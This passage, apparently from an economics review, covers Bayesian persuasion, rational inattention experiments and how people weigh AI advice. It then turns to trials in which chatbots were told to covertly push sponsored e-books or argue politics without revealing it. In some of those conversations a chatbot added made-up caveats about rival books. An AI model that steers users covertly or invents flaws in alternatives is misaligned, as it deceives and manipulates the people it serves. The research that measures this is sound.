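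Martin and Yurukoglu measured each channel's slant from transcripts of its broadcasts, while Liao inferred the signals entirely from votes. Transcripts could have shown whether Fox News ever favored the Democrats, as Liao's estimates for the least educated group imply. Measuring slant also let Martin and Yurukoglu simulate channels with a different slant, and estimating the effect of steering requires that comparison. But the viewers in their model don't discount slant as Bayesian voters would, so the two models could yield different predictions about a more neutral Fox News.

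### Physicians as persuaders

In *Physicians as Persuaders* (2026), Xiang estimates a Bayesian persuasion model of Chinese physicians who advise patients on treatment. In Xiang's account, patients know that the advice may reflect the physician's interests as well as their own. Xiang uses insurance claims in which the physicians' fees and the patients' share of the bill varied at random, rather than comparing places with and without a persuader.

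The study finds that how strongly physicians respond to higher fees depends on how much patients pay themselves. It also concludes that patients who pay less are less skeptical, which makes physicians more likely to steer them toward unnecessary treatment. The prosecutor's rule shows why this can happen. If 30 of 100 patients need a treatment, and better insurance lowers the certainty they require from 50 to 40 percent, a physician under this rule can recommend it to 75 of them instead of 60. The number treated unnecessarily rises from 30 to 45.

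Changes in a persuader's incentives can therefore provide evidence of steering even where everyone has access to the persuader, but inferring steering from them still requires assumptions about beliefs. According to Liao, a 2020 version of Xiang's study assumed that patients' prior beliefs followed a normal distribution.

### What made Fox News measurable

Liao could treat some towns as having no persuader because Fox News was hard to get without cable or a satellite dish. In 2000, only about 2.5 percent of Americans had a fixed broadband subscription, so few could have streamed it. This comparison was possible for only a few years, until nearly all cable companies carried the channel. Fox News also sent the same broadcast to every town that carried it, so it was reasonable to look for one strategy in the votes of many towns. An AI assistant can write a different answer for each user, and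 if anyone can use it online, few places are without it.

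## Experiments on how people learn, update and treat AI advice

Liao's estimate for Fox News assumes that voters learn and update as the theory describes, which can't be checked from election results. Researchers can test this assumption in laboratory experiments, where they set the prior, know the truth and control the stakes. People in these experiments learn more when the stakes are higher, but their learning doesn't follow the entropy formula closely. Experts who get AI advice also make systematic errors in combining it with what they already know.

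### Do people learn as much as it pays to?

*Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition* (Caplin and Dean, 2014) introduces two tests of optimal learning that work even when the researcher doesn't know what information costs. The researcher does need to know the payoffs, the prior, and how often a person chooses each option in each state of the world.

The first test checks whether people make good use of what they know. Suppose the headphones are worth 1 more than the alternative to users they suit and 1 less to everyone else. If the headphones suit only 40 percent of buyers, buyers would have done better on average with the alternative, so they fail the test.

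The second test compares how closely people attend in different situations. Caplin and Dean give an example with two equally likely states and a different correct choice in each. In one problem, the correct choice always pays 10, and a person gets it right three quarters of the time. In another, it pays 10 in one state and 20 in the other, but the same person is right only two thirds of the time. The average payoffs are 7.5 and 10, for a total of 17.5. If the person had attended more closely to the second problem instead, where accuracy was worth more, they could have earned 17.9 for the same total effort. No cost of information can explain this. Caplin and Dean prove that anyone who passes both tests chooses as if weighing better decisions against some cost of information, whatever its form.

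In their experiments, participants looked at 100 red and blue balls on a screen and chose an option whose payoff depended on how many were red. The possible numbers of red balls could be as close as 49 and 51. There was no time limit, so anyone could have counted, but in the simplest problems participants still chose the worse option 32 percent of the time. When the reward for a correct choice rose, accuracy increased from 62 to 77 percent. Of the 46 participants in that experiment, only one clearly failed the first test, and 83 percent showed no significant failure of the second.

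Dean and Neligh (2018), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, used the same kind of display to test how an additional option affects choices. Their 28 participants faced two problems in random order. In one, they chose between a safe option and a second option that paid slightly more in one state and less in the other, so they had little to gain from counting the balls. The other problem included a third option with a large payoff in one state and nothing in the other, which made counting worthwhile. Participants who worked out that the third option would pay nothing often chose the second. In the state where the second option was best, participants chose it 28 percent of the time without the third option and 56 percent of the time with it.

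Liao (2024) looks for this effect in market data, as a sign that learning takes effort. An assistant that mentions a new brand could likewise raise sales of an older brand it doesn't mention.

### The cost of information is not one number

Passing Caplin and Dean's tests shows that some cost of information fits a person's choices. Liao's method requires a specific cost, λ times the mutual information, with the same λ in markets with and without the persuader. Dean and Neligh tested this form of cost by varying only the reward. Their 52 participants had to tell 49 red balls from 51, and a correct answer earned between 5 and 95 percentage points of extra chance of winning $40. If r is the reward and p the probability of a correct answer, the entropy cost implies

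ln[ p / (1 − p) ] = r/λ.

One observation determines λ, which then fixes the accuracy at every other reward. The table gives the average accuracy Dean and Neligh observed, the λ it implies, and the accuracy expected if λ had stayed at its lowest value.

| Reward, in points | Observed accuracy | λ implied by that accuracy | Predicted accuracy with λ = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 7 | 67% |
| 40 | 71% | 45 | 99.7% |
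| 70 | 73% | 72 | Over 99.9% |
| 95 | 75% | 86 | Over 99.9% |

People become more accurate as rewards rise, but far more slowly than the formula predicts. Averaging over people with different costs exaggerates this gap, so Dean and Neligh also checked each participant separately. In 221 comparisons between two reward levels, accuracy rose significantly too slowly 66 times and too quickly 8 times. In the article they published in 2023, they again concluded that a cost linear in entropy doesn't fit.

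An analyst who estimated λ at one level of stakes and used it at another could therefore badly misjudge an assistant's effect. With the λ from the smallest reward, the analyst would expect people to be almost always right when the reward is 95 points. If an assistant raised their actual accuracy from 75 to 90 percent, the analyst would conclude that it had made them worse. Conversely, with the λ from the largest reward, the analyst would expect 51 percent accuracy at the smallest reward, and so would credit an assistant with 16 percentage points that people had achieved by themselves. Comparing the same product at the same price with and without the assistant avoids most of this problem.

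The entropy cost also implies that only payoffs matter for how often people make mistakes. In another experiment, 23 participants had to say whether the number of red balls was above or below a threshold, with $10 for a correct answer however close the number was. Contrary to the prediction, accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points with each additional ball of distance from the threshold. This could distort the utility shocks that Liao infers from market shares. Suppose two defects would each cost a buyer $50, but one is visible in photographs and the other appears only after weeks of use. More people would avoid the visible defect, and the analyst would wrongly infer that it was worse. That error would carry over into the estimated prior, and then into the assistant's estimated strategy.

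Dean and Neligh also tested whether people's final beliefs stay the same when their starting beliefs change. In the headphone example, this property is why an assistant's hints could leave sales unchanged. They told 54 participants that one state had a probability of 50, 60, 75 or 85 percent. Among those who had reason to keep learning, final beliefs changed significantly in only one of six comparisons. But the theory also predicts that people stop looking once the prior is above the certainty they would have reached from a 50 percent prior, and only about 30 percent of the participants who should have stopped did so. Dean and Neligh point out that this may understate how well the theory works, since some screens may have been easier to read than others. For the largest group, 43 percent, the best-fitting cost function was the only one considered that doesn't imply unchanged final beliefs.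 Hints that replace a user's own research may therefore change sales more often than in the headphone example.

People may misjudge how hard it is for them to pay attention. Bronchetti, Kessler and colleagues (2023), in *Is Attention Produced Optimally?*, varied the reward for accuracy and measured how much people would pay to make a task easier. People would pay more when the reward was higher, but the increase was smaller than it would have been if they had judged the difficulty correctly. Feedback and experience didn't reliably correct this. A user's willingness to pay for an assistant is therefore a poor measure of how much the assistant lowers λ.

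*A Check for Rational Inattention* (Howard, 2024) uses field data on millions of online chess moves, where thinking longer about one move leaves less time for later ones. Strong players divided their time well, whereas weaker players spent too long on individual moves. Having less time also led players to depart from the optimum. An analyst who assigns the same λ to all users would miss such differences.

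A researcher who can vary the stakes can also measure the cost of attention instead of assuming its form. In *Rational Inattention, Competitive Supply, and Psychometrics*, Caplin, Csaba and colleagues (2020) recover this cost from choices by treating attention like the output of a firm, whose costs determine how much it supplies at each price.

### Checking before and after free information

In Liao's model, the persuader's signal comes first and people do their own research afterwards. But people may also do research while they know free information is on the way. *Does Free Information Provision Crowd Out Costly Information Acquisition?*, by Aycinena, Elbittar and colleagues, examined how this changes what people will pay for. In the experiment, 156 students in Guatemala and the United States guessed whether a jar was red or blue. Sixty of the jar's 100 balls had its color. Participants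 saw four randomly drawn balls for free and could buy up to five more draws, but some had to decide before seeing all the free ones.

Suppose someone has already seen all four free balls, three red and one blue. Buying one or two more can't reverse that lead, so a small purchase can't change the best guess. Now suppose the person has seen two red balls and knows that two more free balls are coming. The jar is just as likely to be red as in the first situation, but if both free balls turn out blue, a single purchased ball will break the tie. When different participants faced the two situations, 35 percent bought at least one ball in the first and 54 percent in the second. When the same participants faced both, the figures were 31 and 41 percent. When the evidence so far was evenly split, participants bought less if more free balls were coming.

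A user who plans to ask an assistant at the end may therefore do more research beforehand, while one who asks first may do less. An analyst who assumes the advice always comes first could mistake this extra research for a fall in λ.

Aycinena and colleagues also found that participants bought more information overall than would have maximized their earnings, and that risk aversion didn't explain the excess. If users check advice just as eagerly, an analyst who predicted their checking from its monetary cost would overestimate how far a company could tilt its advice before users started to check it.

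### Do people discount a persuader they understand?

The judge in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example knows the prosecutor's rule and discounts a "guilty" result accordingly. *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2019) tested whether real people do this by pairing senders with receivers. The receiver earned money for correctly guessing the color of a ball, which had a one-third chance of being red. The sender earned money only if the receiver guessed red. The sender announced a rule linking messages to colors, then learned the ball's color and could secretly choose a different message. The receiver saw the message from the announced rule with a probability of 20, 80 or 100 percent, depending on the version of the experiment, and both players knew this probability.

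Receivers understood that a rule means little when the sender can usually abandon it. When a "red" message would make red more likely than blue under the announced rule, they guessed red about 40 percentage points more often if the rule was fully binding than if it applied only 20 percent of the time.

But they did not update or choose exactly as Bayesians would. A Bayesian in this game guesses red once the probability of red reaches 50 percent. Most receivers also had a cutoff, but it differed from person to person, so the group's guesses changed gradually as the evidence became stronger. A sender's best strategy was therefore more honest than the prosecutor's rule, which leaves the judge exactly at the cutoff.

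In a market, differences in users' cutoffs could hide dishonest advice. Suppose an assistant follows the prosecutor's rule and recommends headphones to the 30 users in 100 whom they suit and to 30 of the 70 whom they don't. Users can't do any research, so a recommendation leaves them 50 percent sure that the headphones suit them. If half of the users need to be only 40 percent sure to buy and the other half need to be 60 percent sure, then half of the 60 users who get a recommendation buy. An analyst who assumed a cutoff of 50 percent for everyone would see 30 percent of all users buy and could conclude that the assistant was perfectly honest.

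Senders also made mistakes. In the version where the rule applied 80 percent of the time, 30 percent of their strategies were to send the "red" message whatever the color, both in the announced rule and afterwards. The message then gives the receiver no information about the color, so these senders gave up the advantage of being able to commit. Liao's method doesn't require the persuader to do well, because it estimates the strategy from choices rather than deriving it from the persuader's interests. It does require receivers to know the strategy, and in this experiment they could see the announced rule on their screens.

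The users of an AI assistant don't see its rule. Fréchette and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which senders couldn't commit to a rule. Receivers tended to be too trusting when senders could lie. When senders could only withhold the truth, receivers were not suspicious enough of silence, as Jin and colleagues also found. An assistant that doesn't mention the fragile ear pads relies on this lack of suspicion. A fully Bayesian buyer who knew how the assistant worked would treat the omission as a bad sign. An analyst who assumed that buyers did this would underestimate how much the omission had raised sales, and might attribute the rest to the product's quality.

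### How radiologists combine AI predictions with their own

In an experiment reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) gave professional radiologists an AI's predictions, information about the case that the AI didn't have, or both. The extra case information improved the radiologists' performance, but the AI's predictions made no difference on average. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the radiologists giving the predictions too little weight and wrongly treating them as independent of their own information.

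To see what each error does, write p₀ for the chance that the headphones are good before any evidence and p for the chance afterwards. When two pieces of evidence are independent given the truth, Bayes' rule adds them up:

ln[ p / (1 − p) ] = ln[ p₀ / (1 − p₀) ] + own evidence + AI evidence.

Suppose a buyer thinks a pair of headphones has a 50 percent chance of being good, then reads favorable reviews from a site that is right 80 percent of the time. The odds that the headphones are good are now 4 to 1, or 80 percent. An assistant that is also right 80 percent of the time then recommends them. If its information is independent of the reviews, the odds rise to 16 to 1 and the buyer should be 94 percent sure. If the assistant only summarized the same reviews, the buyer should remain 80 percent sure. A buyer who gives the assistant's evidence half its proper weight and treats it as independent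 ends up at 8 to 1, or 89 percent, either way, which is too cautious in the first case and too confident in the second.

An analyst who assumed that buyers update correctly could also underestimate or overestimate the assistant's influence. If the advice was independent, buyers' weak response would lead the analyst to infer that the assistant was less accurate than it was. If the advice only summarized what buyers already knew, the analyst would infer that it had given them new information. Market shares don't show how much the assistant's information overlaps with the buyers' own, and an assistant that searches the web is likely to read many of the same pages as its users.

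Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless people can correct these errors, it is usually best to leave a case entirely to the radiologist or entirely to the AI. The problem extends beyond radiology. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) cites a review of 53 articles, only 16 of which found that people with an algorithm's help did better than both the algorithm alone and people without help. However, radiologists are experts with strong opinions of their own, whereas shoppers who know little about headphones might give an assistant's advice too much weight.

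### Guessing where an AI will be right

Users who don't know an assistant's strategy have to guess it from experience. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied how people do this for large language models. Participants saw what a model got right or wrong, then judged where else it would succeed. From about 19,000 of these judgments across 79 tasks, Vafa and colleagues found that people generalize in consistent ways that software can predict. But the models didn't always succeed where people expected. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models, such as GPT-4, could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them.

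For example, suppose people trust a weak model with only 20 questions out of 100, and it gets 19 right. A better model impresses them, so they trust it with 80 questions, and it gets 72 right. If each mistake does as much harm as ten correct answers do good, people end up 9 correct answers ahead with the weak model and 8 behind with the better one. GPT-4 is now an old model, but greater ability alone doesn't solve the problem, because the mistakes come from a mismatch between what the model can do and what people expect of it.

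These results bear on the assumption that people know the persuader's strategy. Suppose the headphones suit 30 users in 100, an honest assistant recommends them to exactly those 30, and users buy if they are at least 50 percent sure that the headphones suit them. If users wrongly think that the assistant also recommends the headphones to 40 of the other 70, a recommendation makes them only 43 percent sure, and nobody buys. An analyst who assumes that users know the assistant's strategy would wrongly infer that it had given them no useful information. If users instead think that the assistant is more accurate than it is, they follow bad advice, and the same analyst will overestimate the quality of the advice. Since users' expectations vary by task, an analyst could make the first error with headphones and the second with insurance.

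How often people follow an AI doesn't show whether they understand when it is right. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) separate the two by recording people's answers before showing them the AI's. They define reliance as the fraction of disagreements in which the person ends up with the AI's answer, and compare it with what a rational person would do.

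Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions. The AI is right 90 percent of the time on 60 of them and 40 percent of the time on the other 40. Someone who can tell the two kinds apart should follow the AI on the 60 questions and their own judgment on the other 40, which gives 78 correct answers. Always following the AI gives 70. Someone who follows the AI on 60 questions picked at random relies on it as often as the first person but gets only 54 right. All of that loss comes from failing to distinguish good advice from bad. Guo and colleagues reanalyzed three earlier experiments and found sources of loss that the original interpretations had missed.

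Market shares don't show which advice people followed. Even if an analyst knew that users followed 60 percent of an assistant's recommendations, the analyst couldn't tell from that figure whether they chose carefully or at random.

### Changing choices without changing beliefs

Besides changing what people believe about the options, a recommendation can make it unpleasant to choose anything else. McLaughlin and Spiess describe their earlier model, from 2022, in which an algorithm's advice acts through a reference point, the point from which people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss. If the recommended option becomes the reference point, going against it can feel like a loss. A default can have a similar effect. If an assistant has already put the headphones in the cart, some users will leave them there to save effort. A judge who follows an algorithm's advice to release a defendant may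 expect less blame if the defendant commits another crime.

This breaks the link between choices and information. Suppose again that the headphones suit 30 users in 100 and that users can't do research. An assistant recommends the headphones to all 100 users, who know that everyone gets the same recommendation and so learn nothing from it. But 30 of the users dislike going against a recommendation, and choosing the alternative feels as bad to them as losing 0.5. This lowers how sure they must be to buy from 50 percent to 25 percent. They are 30 percent sure, so all 30 buy. An honest assistant would have led to the same share of purchases. An analyst who assumed that advice works only through beliefs could therefore conclude that this assistant was honest, although only 9 of the 30 buyers got headphones that suit them.

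The problem remains when people can do research. If users dislike going against a recommendation, this has the same effect on their choices as liking the color of the headphones did earlier. An analyst could again mistake this dislike for overoptimism and wrongly conclude that the assistant had changed users' beliefs.

Concern for one's reputation can have the opposite effect. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Attribution and Persuasion*, model a professional who wants to appear competent. If the AI points out a shadow on an X-ray that a radiologist overlooked, the radiologist can accept the correction and still appear to have good judgment. If both noticed the shadow but interpret it differently, following the AI suggests that its judgment is better. In the model, less skilled professionals therefore reject correct advice to resemble skilled ones. An analyst who overlooked this motive would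 underestimate how informative the advice was. The motive should matter less for someone shopping alone.

In the same model, an AI that gives no reasons can sometimes persuade a professional when explaining itself would fail, because the professional has to allow that it may have noticed something they missed. Hiding the reasons can also lead the professional to check more, because they can't judge the advice by the AI's evidence. A company that removed explanations from its assistant's answers could therefore increase both the assistant's influence and the amount of research users do. An analyst might mistake the extra research for a sign that information had become easier to get.

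McLaughlin and Spiess's 2024 framework does not require knowing why people follow advice. It describes each person by the choice they would make without a recommendation and the choices they would make with each possible one. Its main assumption, similar to Jun and Lee's monotonicity, is that a recommendation never pushes anyone away from what it recommends. People's responses then depend only on what they would have chosen alone and on whether they comply.

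In an online experiment, each participant made 25 hypothetical hiring decisions with help from a randomly assigned algorithm. Participants did best with an algorithm designed on the assumption that people follow advice only when they are unsure. Those who used it outperformed both people without help and the best algorithm on its own.

An analyst who randomly gives some users tilted advice, some neutral advice and some none can measure both the total effect of the advice and the effect of steering. To predict the effect of a different strategy, the analyst also needs to know why people comply. Users who follow an assistant because they believe it is accurate may stop once they learn that its advice has become worse, whereas users who dislike going against a recommendation may continue. A researcher could distinguish the two by telling some participants that the recommendation was chosen by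 a coin flip. If they still chose the recommended product more often, the difference could not come from anything they had learned about the product.

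## Randomized experiments with AI assistants that steer choices

Researchers who control an assistant can randomly give people tilted or neutral advice and compare the two groups' choices, so they don't have to infer the advice from market shares. Salvi and colleagues did this in the e-book experiment from the first section, where steering redirected about a third of all choices. Effects were much smaller in trials where people could ignore the assistant or where the subject it promoted rarely came up.

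### A bookshop with secret sponsors

In January and February 2026, Salvi and colleagues asked 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States to pick one book, which they expected to receive. The catalog held 5,495 Kindle titles with an average price of $7.40. Some participants used a search engine, and the others talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models (Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek v3.2 or Qwen3 235b). Each time the chatbot searched the catalog, it got the five closest matches, and the software secretly picked one at random as the sponsored title. In the search engine, two of the ten results on each page were sponsored.

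There were five versions of the shop:

- Search placement: the search engine put the sponsored titles at the top of each page.
- Chat placement: the chatbot showed the sponsored title first but used the catalog's own descriptions for every book.
- Persuasion: the chatbot had instructions to push the sponsored title strongly and never reveal this.
- Labeled persuasion: the chatbot pushed just as hard, but participants knew beforehand that it would promote some products, and a "Sponsored" label marked each one.
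- Covert persuasion: the chatbot had instructions to push the sponsored title without arousing suspicion.

| Version | Chose a sponsored title | Noticed any bias | Detection accuracy | Kept the book instead of $1 | Change after debriefing, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% | 33.1% | −1.2 |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% | 30.3% | −3.2 |
| Persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% | 37.6% | −5.2 |
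| Labeled persuasion | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% | 38.7% | −5.0 |
| Covert persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% | 38.2% | −5.2 |

Detection accuracy is the fraction of the books a participant named as promoted that were sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero, and accuracy is low mainly because most people noticed none. Those who did notice the bias in the persuasion version were correct on 80 percent of the books they named.

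Someone picking at random would choose a sponsored title about 20 percent of the time. Moving from the search engine to the chatbot added 4.4 points, too little to distinguish from zero. Telling the chatbot to persuade added another 34.4 points, so steering accounts for almost all of the 38.8-point difference between search placement and persuasion. The five models did not differ significantly.

The persuasion rate against search placement is

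θ = (0.612 − 0.224) / (1 − 0.224) = 0.388 / 0.776 = 50 percent.

The comparison with chat placement isolates the effect of steering and gives the 47 percent persuasion rate from the first section, with sampling error putting it between about 40 and 54 percent. The same calculation gives 39 percent for labeled persuasion and 19 percent for covert persuasion. Because everyone used the version of the shop they were assigned, the experiment gives a single value for each rate, whereas regional data gave only a range. The rates still depend on the assumption that the push didn't discourage anyone from choosing a sponsored title.

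After choosing, participants could swap their book for $1. Between 30 and 39 percent kept it, with no significant differences between versions. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbot had created real conviction. But about two thirds of participants gave up a book worth several dollars for one dollar, so most of them can't have cared much which book they had picked. Rational inattention predicts that people check little when little is at stake, so steering may work less well for purchases that matter more to the buyer.

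The researchers then revealed which titles were sponsored and let participants decide again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in all three persuasion versions. In the unlabeled version, 26 of the 152 people who had kept their book now took the dollar, and 5 people switched from the dollar to the book.

### Why the labels hardly helped

Sponsorship was assigned at random, so it was unrelated to a book's quality or its fit with the reader. Participants who knew this and ignored the push would have chosen a sponsored title about 27 percent of the time, the rate under chat placement. With labels and a warning, 55.5 percent of participants still chose one. The labels reduced the 34.4-point effect by an estimated 5.7 points, with a margin of error from a 15-point reduction to a 4-point increase. The labeled version ran two weeks after the unlabeled one, with newly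 recruited participants, so this comparison is a little weaker than one within a single trial.

One explanation is that participants didn't know the chatbot's strategy even when they saw the labels. Nobody had told them that sponsorship was random, and they may have assumed that publishers pay to promote their better books. The chatbot sometimes encouraged this assumption by presenting sponsorship as a mark of quality. The debriefing also supports this explanation, because it reduced the share who kept their book by as much in the labeled version as in the others, even though participants there already knew which titles were sponsored. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the label but didn't apply it to what the chatbot told them.

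However, readers who understood the strategy perfectly might also have chosen the sponsored book most of the time, because the chatbot made that book easier to learn about. Its descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average than those of the other books, which often got only a flat phrase or two. The researchers had also asked participants not to look the books up elsewhere.

Suppose each of the five books has a 60 percent chance of suiting the reader. If the chatbot describes all five fully and honestly, readers choose the sponsored book 20 percent of the time, as often as any other. If it honestly describes only the sponsored book, a sensible reader takes that book if it suits them and otherwise picks another without knowing whether it will. The sponsored book's share triples to 60 percent, although nobody believes anything false. Readers are still worse off, because only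 84 percent of them end up with a book that suits them, compared with 99 percent when all five are described.

The sponsored share would also be 60 percent if half of all readers were gullible and took whatever the chatbot praised, while the other half compared all five books properly. In that case, 79 percent of readers would get a book that suited them. Only data on whether people liked their books could distinguish the two cases. Participants rated how well their chosen book fit them, but only before reading it, and these ratings hardly differed between versions.

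The conversations provide some evidence for the first case. Participants were most likely to choose the sponsored title when the chatbot added caveats to the other books or described them flatly. The labels barely changed the chatbot's descriptions, which would explain why they had so little effect. In the covert version, the chatbot had instructions to keep descriptions similar in length, and the gap in length shrank to 29 words and the sponsored share fell to 40.7 percent. But the chatbot also praised the sponsored books less in that version, and a made-up caveat about a rival does more than withhold information. The chatbot chose its tactics in response to each conversation, so the associations may not be causal. An experiment that gave every book an equally detailed description and varied only the praise would help separate the two explanations.

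Either explanation would be a problem for Liao's method, which assumes that users know the strategy and that learning takes the same effort with and without the persuader. An analyst who made both assumptions might see that readers followed most recommendations and conclude that the promoted books were usually the best match, even though the software had picked them at random.

An earlier experiment also suggests that noticing the steering gives people limited protection. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 promote one of two products, chosen at random, before a hypothetical purchase. Switching which product GPT-4 promoted changed a product's share of choices by 45 percentage points among the 39 percent of participants who noticed no steering, and by 30 points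 among the 61 percent who did. The experiment had no neutral version, so these figures measure the difference between steering toward one product and steering toward the other, which is larger than the effect of either compared with neutral advice.

### Steering that cancels out in the sales figures

The bookshop's software drew the sponsored titles separately for each participant, so a book that the chatbot pushed to one reader was an unsponsored alternative for another. Each title's total sales may therefore not show the chatbot's influence.

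Take five equally popular books that always appear together. Under persuasion, a book's share is 61.2 percent when it is sponsored, and the other four split the remaining 38.8 percent, or 9.7 percent each. Each book is sponsored one fifth of the time, so its overall share is

0.2 × 61.2 + 0.8 × 9.7 = 20 percent.

Under chat placement, the same calculation gives

0.2 × 26.8 + 0.8 × 18.3 = 20 percent.

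Steering has redirected 34 choices in every 100, but no book's total has changed.

The cancellation is less exact when some books are more popular than others. Suppose one book would get 40 percent of choices under neutral advice and the other four 15 percent each. If 47 percent of readers take whichever book is sponsored and the rest choose as before, the favorite falls to 31 percent and the others rise to 17 percent each. An analyst might notice that best sellers were losing share but would have no particular reason to suspect the chatbot.

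Most advertisers want to promote the same product to everyone, which would change that product's market share. But if an assistant promoted whichever brand had paid the most to reach each user, part of its steering could cancel out, as it does in the bookshop. Liao's method compares average shares, so it would underestimate this kind of influence or miss it entirely.

### Measuring beliefs as well as choices

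The bookshop experiment can't show whether the chatbot changed what readers believed about the books or how easily they could learn about them, because nobody asked readers what they expected of each book before and after the advice. In *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022) collected such beliefs in a field experiment on MovieLens, a noncommercial movie recommendation site. But MovieLens makes its recommendations with an algorithm that predicts ratings, without conversation, and its operators have no reason to steer anyone.

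For each user, the researchers took the 750 unwatched movies with the highest predicted ratings and grouped them in threes by rank. They randomly assigned one movie from each group to a set that the site could recommend, one to a set that it would only ask the user about, and one to a control set. For six months, about 1,000 users regularly reported the ratings they expected to give certain movies and how sure they were. Asking about a movie brings it to a user's attention without recommending it, so the second set shows the effect of exposure alone.

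Users watched 1.2 percent of the movies in the control set. Exposure added 0.2 percentage points, while a recommendation added 1.8. When users had been unsure about a movie, a recommendation made them more certain and moved their expected rating toward the site's prediction. Users were also more likely to watch movies that they expected to rate higher and were more certain about. So most of the recommendation's effect came from something other than reminding users that the movie existed, and changed beliefs probably explain part of it.

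Recommendations also led users to do more research. Recommending a movie raised the chance that a user visited its detail page by 4.5 percentage points from a base of 1.2 percent, whereas exposure alone had no effect. Aridor and colleagues attribute this partly to recommendations making information easier to get, since the details were one click away. But research can also increase when information is no easier to get. In the earlier headphone example, raising a user's belief from 20 to 40 percent was enough to start them researching at the same λ. Measuring beliefs before and after the recommendation helps separate the two explanations, because an analyst can then work out how much extra research the change in belief would explain.

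The data also allow a partial check of the assumption that people's priors are correct. On average, the ratings that users expected to give matched the ones they gave after watching. This check covers only movies they decided to watch, and an average can hide large errors in both directions, but purely behavioral data would not allow even this much. *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (2024) describes a follow-up that collects people's beliefs about some movies before they choose, selected to help predict their beliefs about the rest of the catalog. A trial of an AI assistant could ask the same questions about products, although the questions might make users think harder about the products than they normally would.

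### Trials in real shops

Companies usually want to know whether an assistant increases sales, so their trials tend to measure its total effect. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) studied seven uses of generative AI at a large international shopping platform in 2023 and 2024. The largest gain came from a chatbot that answered questions before a purchase. Sales were 16.3 percent higher among customers who had access to it than among those with no live help. Across the platform's AI tools, the gains came mostly from more people buying rather than larger orders.

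Returns didn't increase and ratings didn't fall, which is some evidence that the AI tools had not simply made customers too optimistic. Fang and colleagues say the chatbot could have worked by informing customers, persuading them, or both, and that their data can't separate the two. One of the researchers worked for the platform and two were its consultants.

*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) compared two assistants with each other as well as with no assistant. From May to September 2026, software randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors on 100 websites, mostly shops and travel companies, to see no chatbot, a sales chatbot called Javo, or GPT-5.2 in an identical chat window. On 20 of the sites, another group could chat with human staff. Revenue per visitor was 10 percent higher with Javo than with no chatbot, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 15 percent. Among visitors who used the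 chat, 21.6 percent more made a purchase, booking or inquiry with Javo than with GPT-5.2.

The second comparison comes close to measuring the effect of steering, since both groups saw the same window and only the model behind it differed. But GPT-5.2 also had instructions to sell, so neither group got neutral advice. Some of Javo's advantage could come from understanding customers better. It more often asked what they needed before recommending anything, and its return rates were no higher than those without a chatbot.

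These numbers may be unreliable because Tannenbaum runs the company that sells Javo and the trial had no independent statistical review. The results are also hard to reconcile. Only 8 percent of visitors used the chat. By the trial's planning figures, they would account for about 29 percent of purchases, so a 21.6 percent increase among them should raise total purchases by about 6 percent. But Tannenbaum reports that revenue per visitor was 16.9 percent higher with Javo than with GPT-5.2. Larger orders might explain some of the difference. Taken together, the revenue figures would also mean that websites earned about 6 percent less with GPT-5.2 than with no chatbot.

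The low rate of use affects how to interpret the bookshop experiment, because everyone in the chat versions had to shop through the chatbot. If steering moved 34 percent of users' choices toward a product but only 8 percent of shoppers used the assistant, the product's share would rise by less than 3 percentage points. An analyst could easily mistake a change of that size for the effect of a discount.

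Trials can also measure how much customers spend and the quality of what they buy. ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, describes experimental evidence that people who rely on conversational AI for shopping advice tend to spend more without getting better products. A persuasion rate for a single brand would not measure this kind of harm.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

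An assistant has even fewer opportunities to steer users who haven't asked about what it is promoting. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own general-purpose chatbot and paid 3,160 US voters to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks of ordinary use, the chatbot began arguing against some participants' views on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone), but only when there was a natural opening in the conversation. The other participants kept the unmodified chatbot, and some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

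Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a yes-or-no vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, these shifts correspond to about 1 point for covert persuasion, which is indistinguishable from zero, and 21 points for the open conversation.

One reason is that the message seldom reached people. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had had a conversation that mentioned basic income. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to everyone's home page, which raised that share to 60 percent by the end. Even so, basic income came up in only about 3.4 percent of the group's conversations.

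But rare exposure doesn't explain the whole difference. Being in the covert group raised the chance of encountering the intended argument by 51 points. Dividing the average effect by this figure gives the effect on people who encountered the argument because of their assignment:

0.034 / 0.51 = 0.07 standard deviations.

This is still only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The passages about basic income had a median length of 54 words in the covert conversations, compared with 212 in the open one. Participants whose earlier conversations had offered more openings heard the argument more than twice as often but were no more persuaded.

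The weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect built up over time, and it may have faded quickly. The effect was 0.099 standard deviations among people whose conversations had offered an opening in the 24 hours before the final survey, and 0.059 when the window was a week. These groups depend on what people happened to discuss, so the comparison is only suggestive. The open conversation has an advantage here because the researchers measured its effect immediately afterwards.

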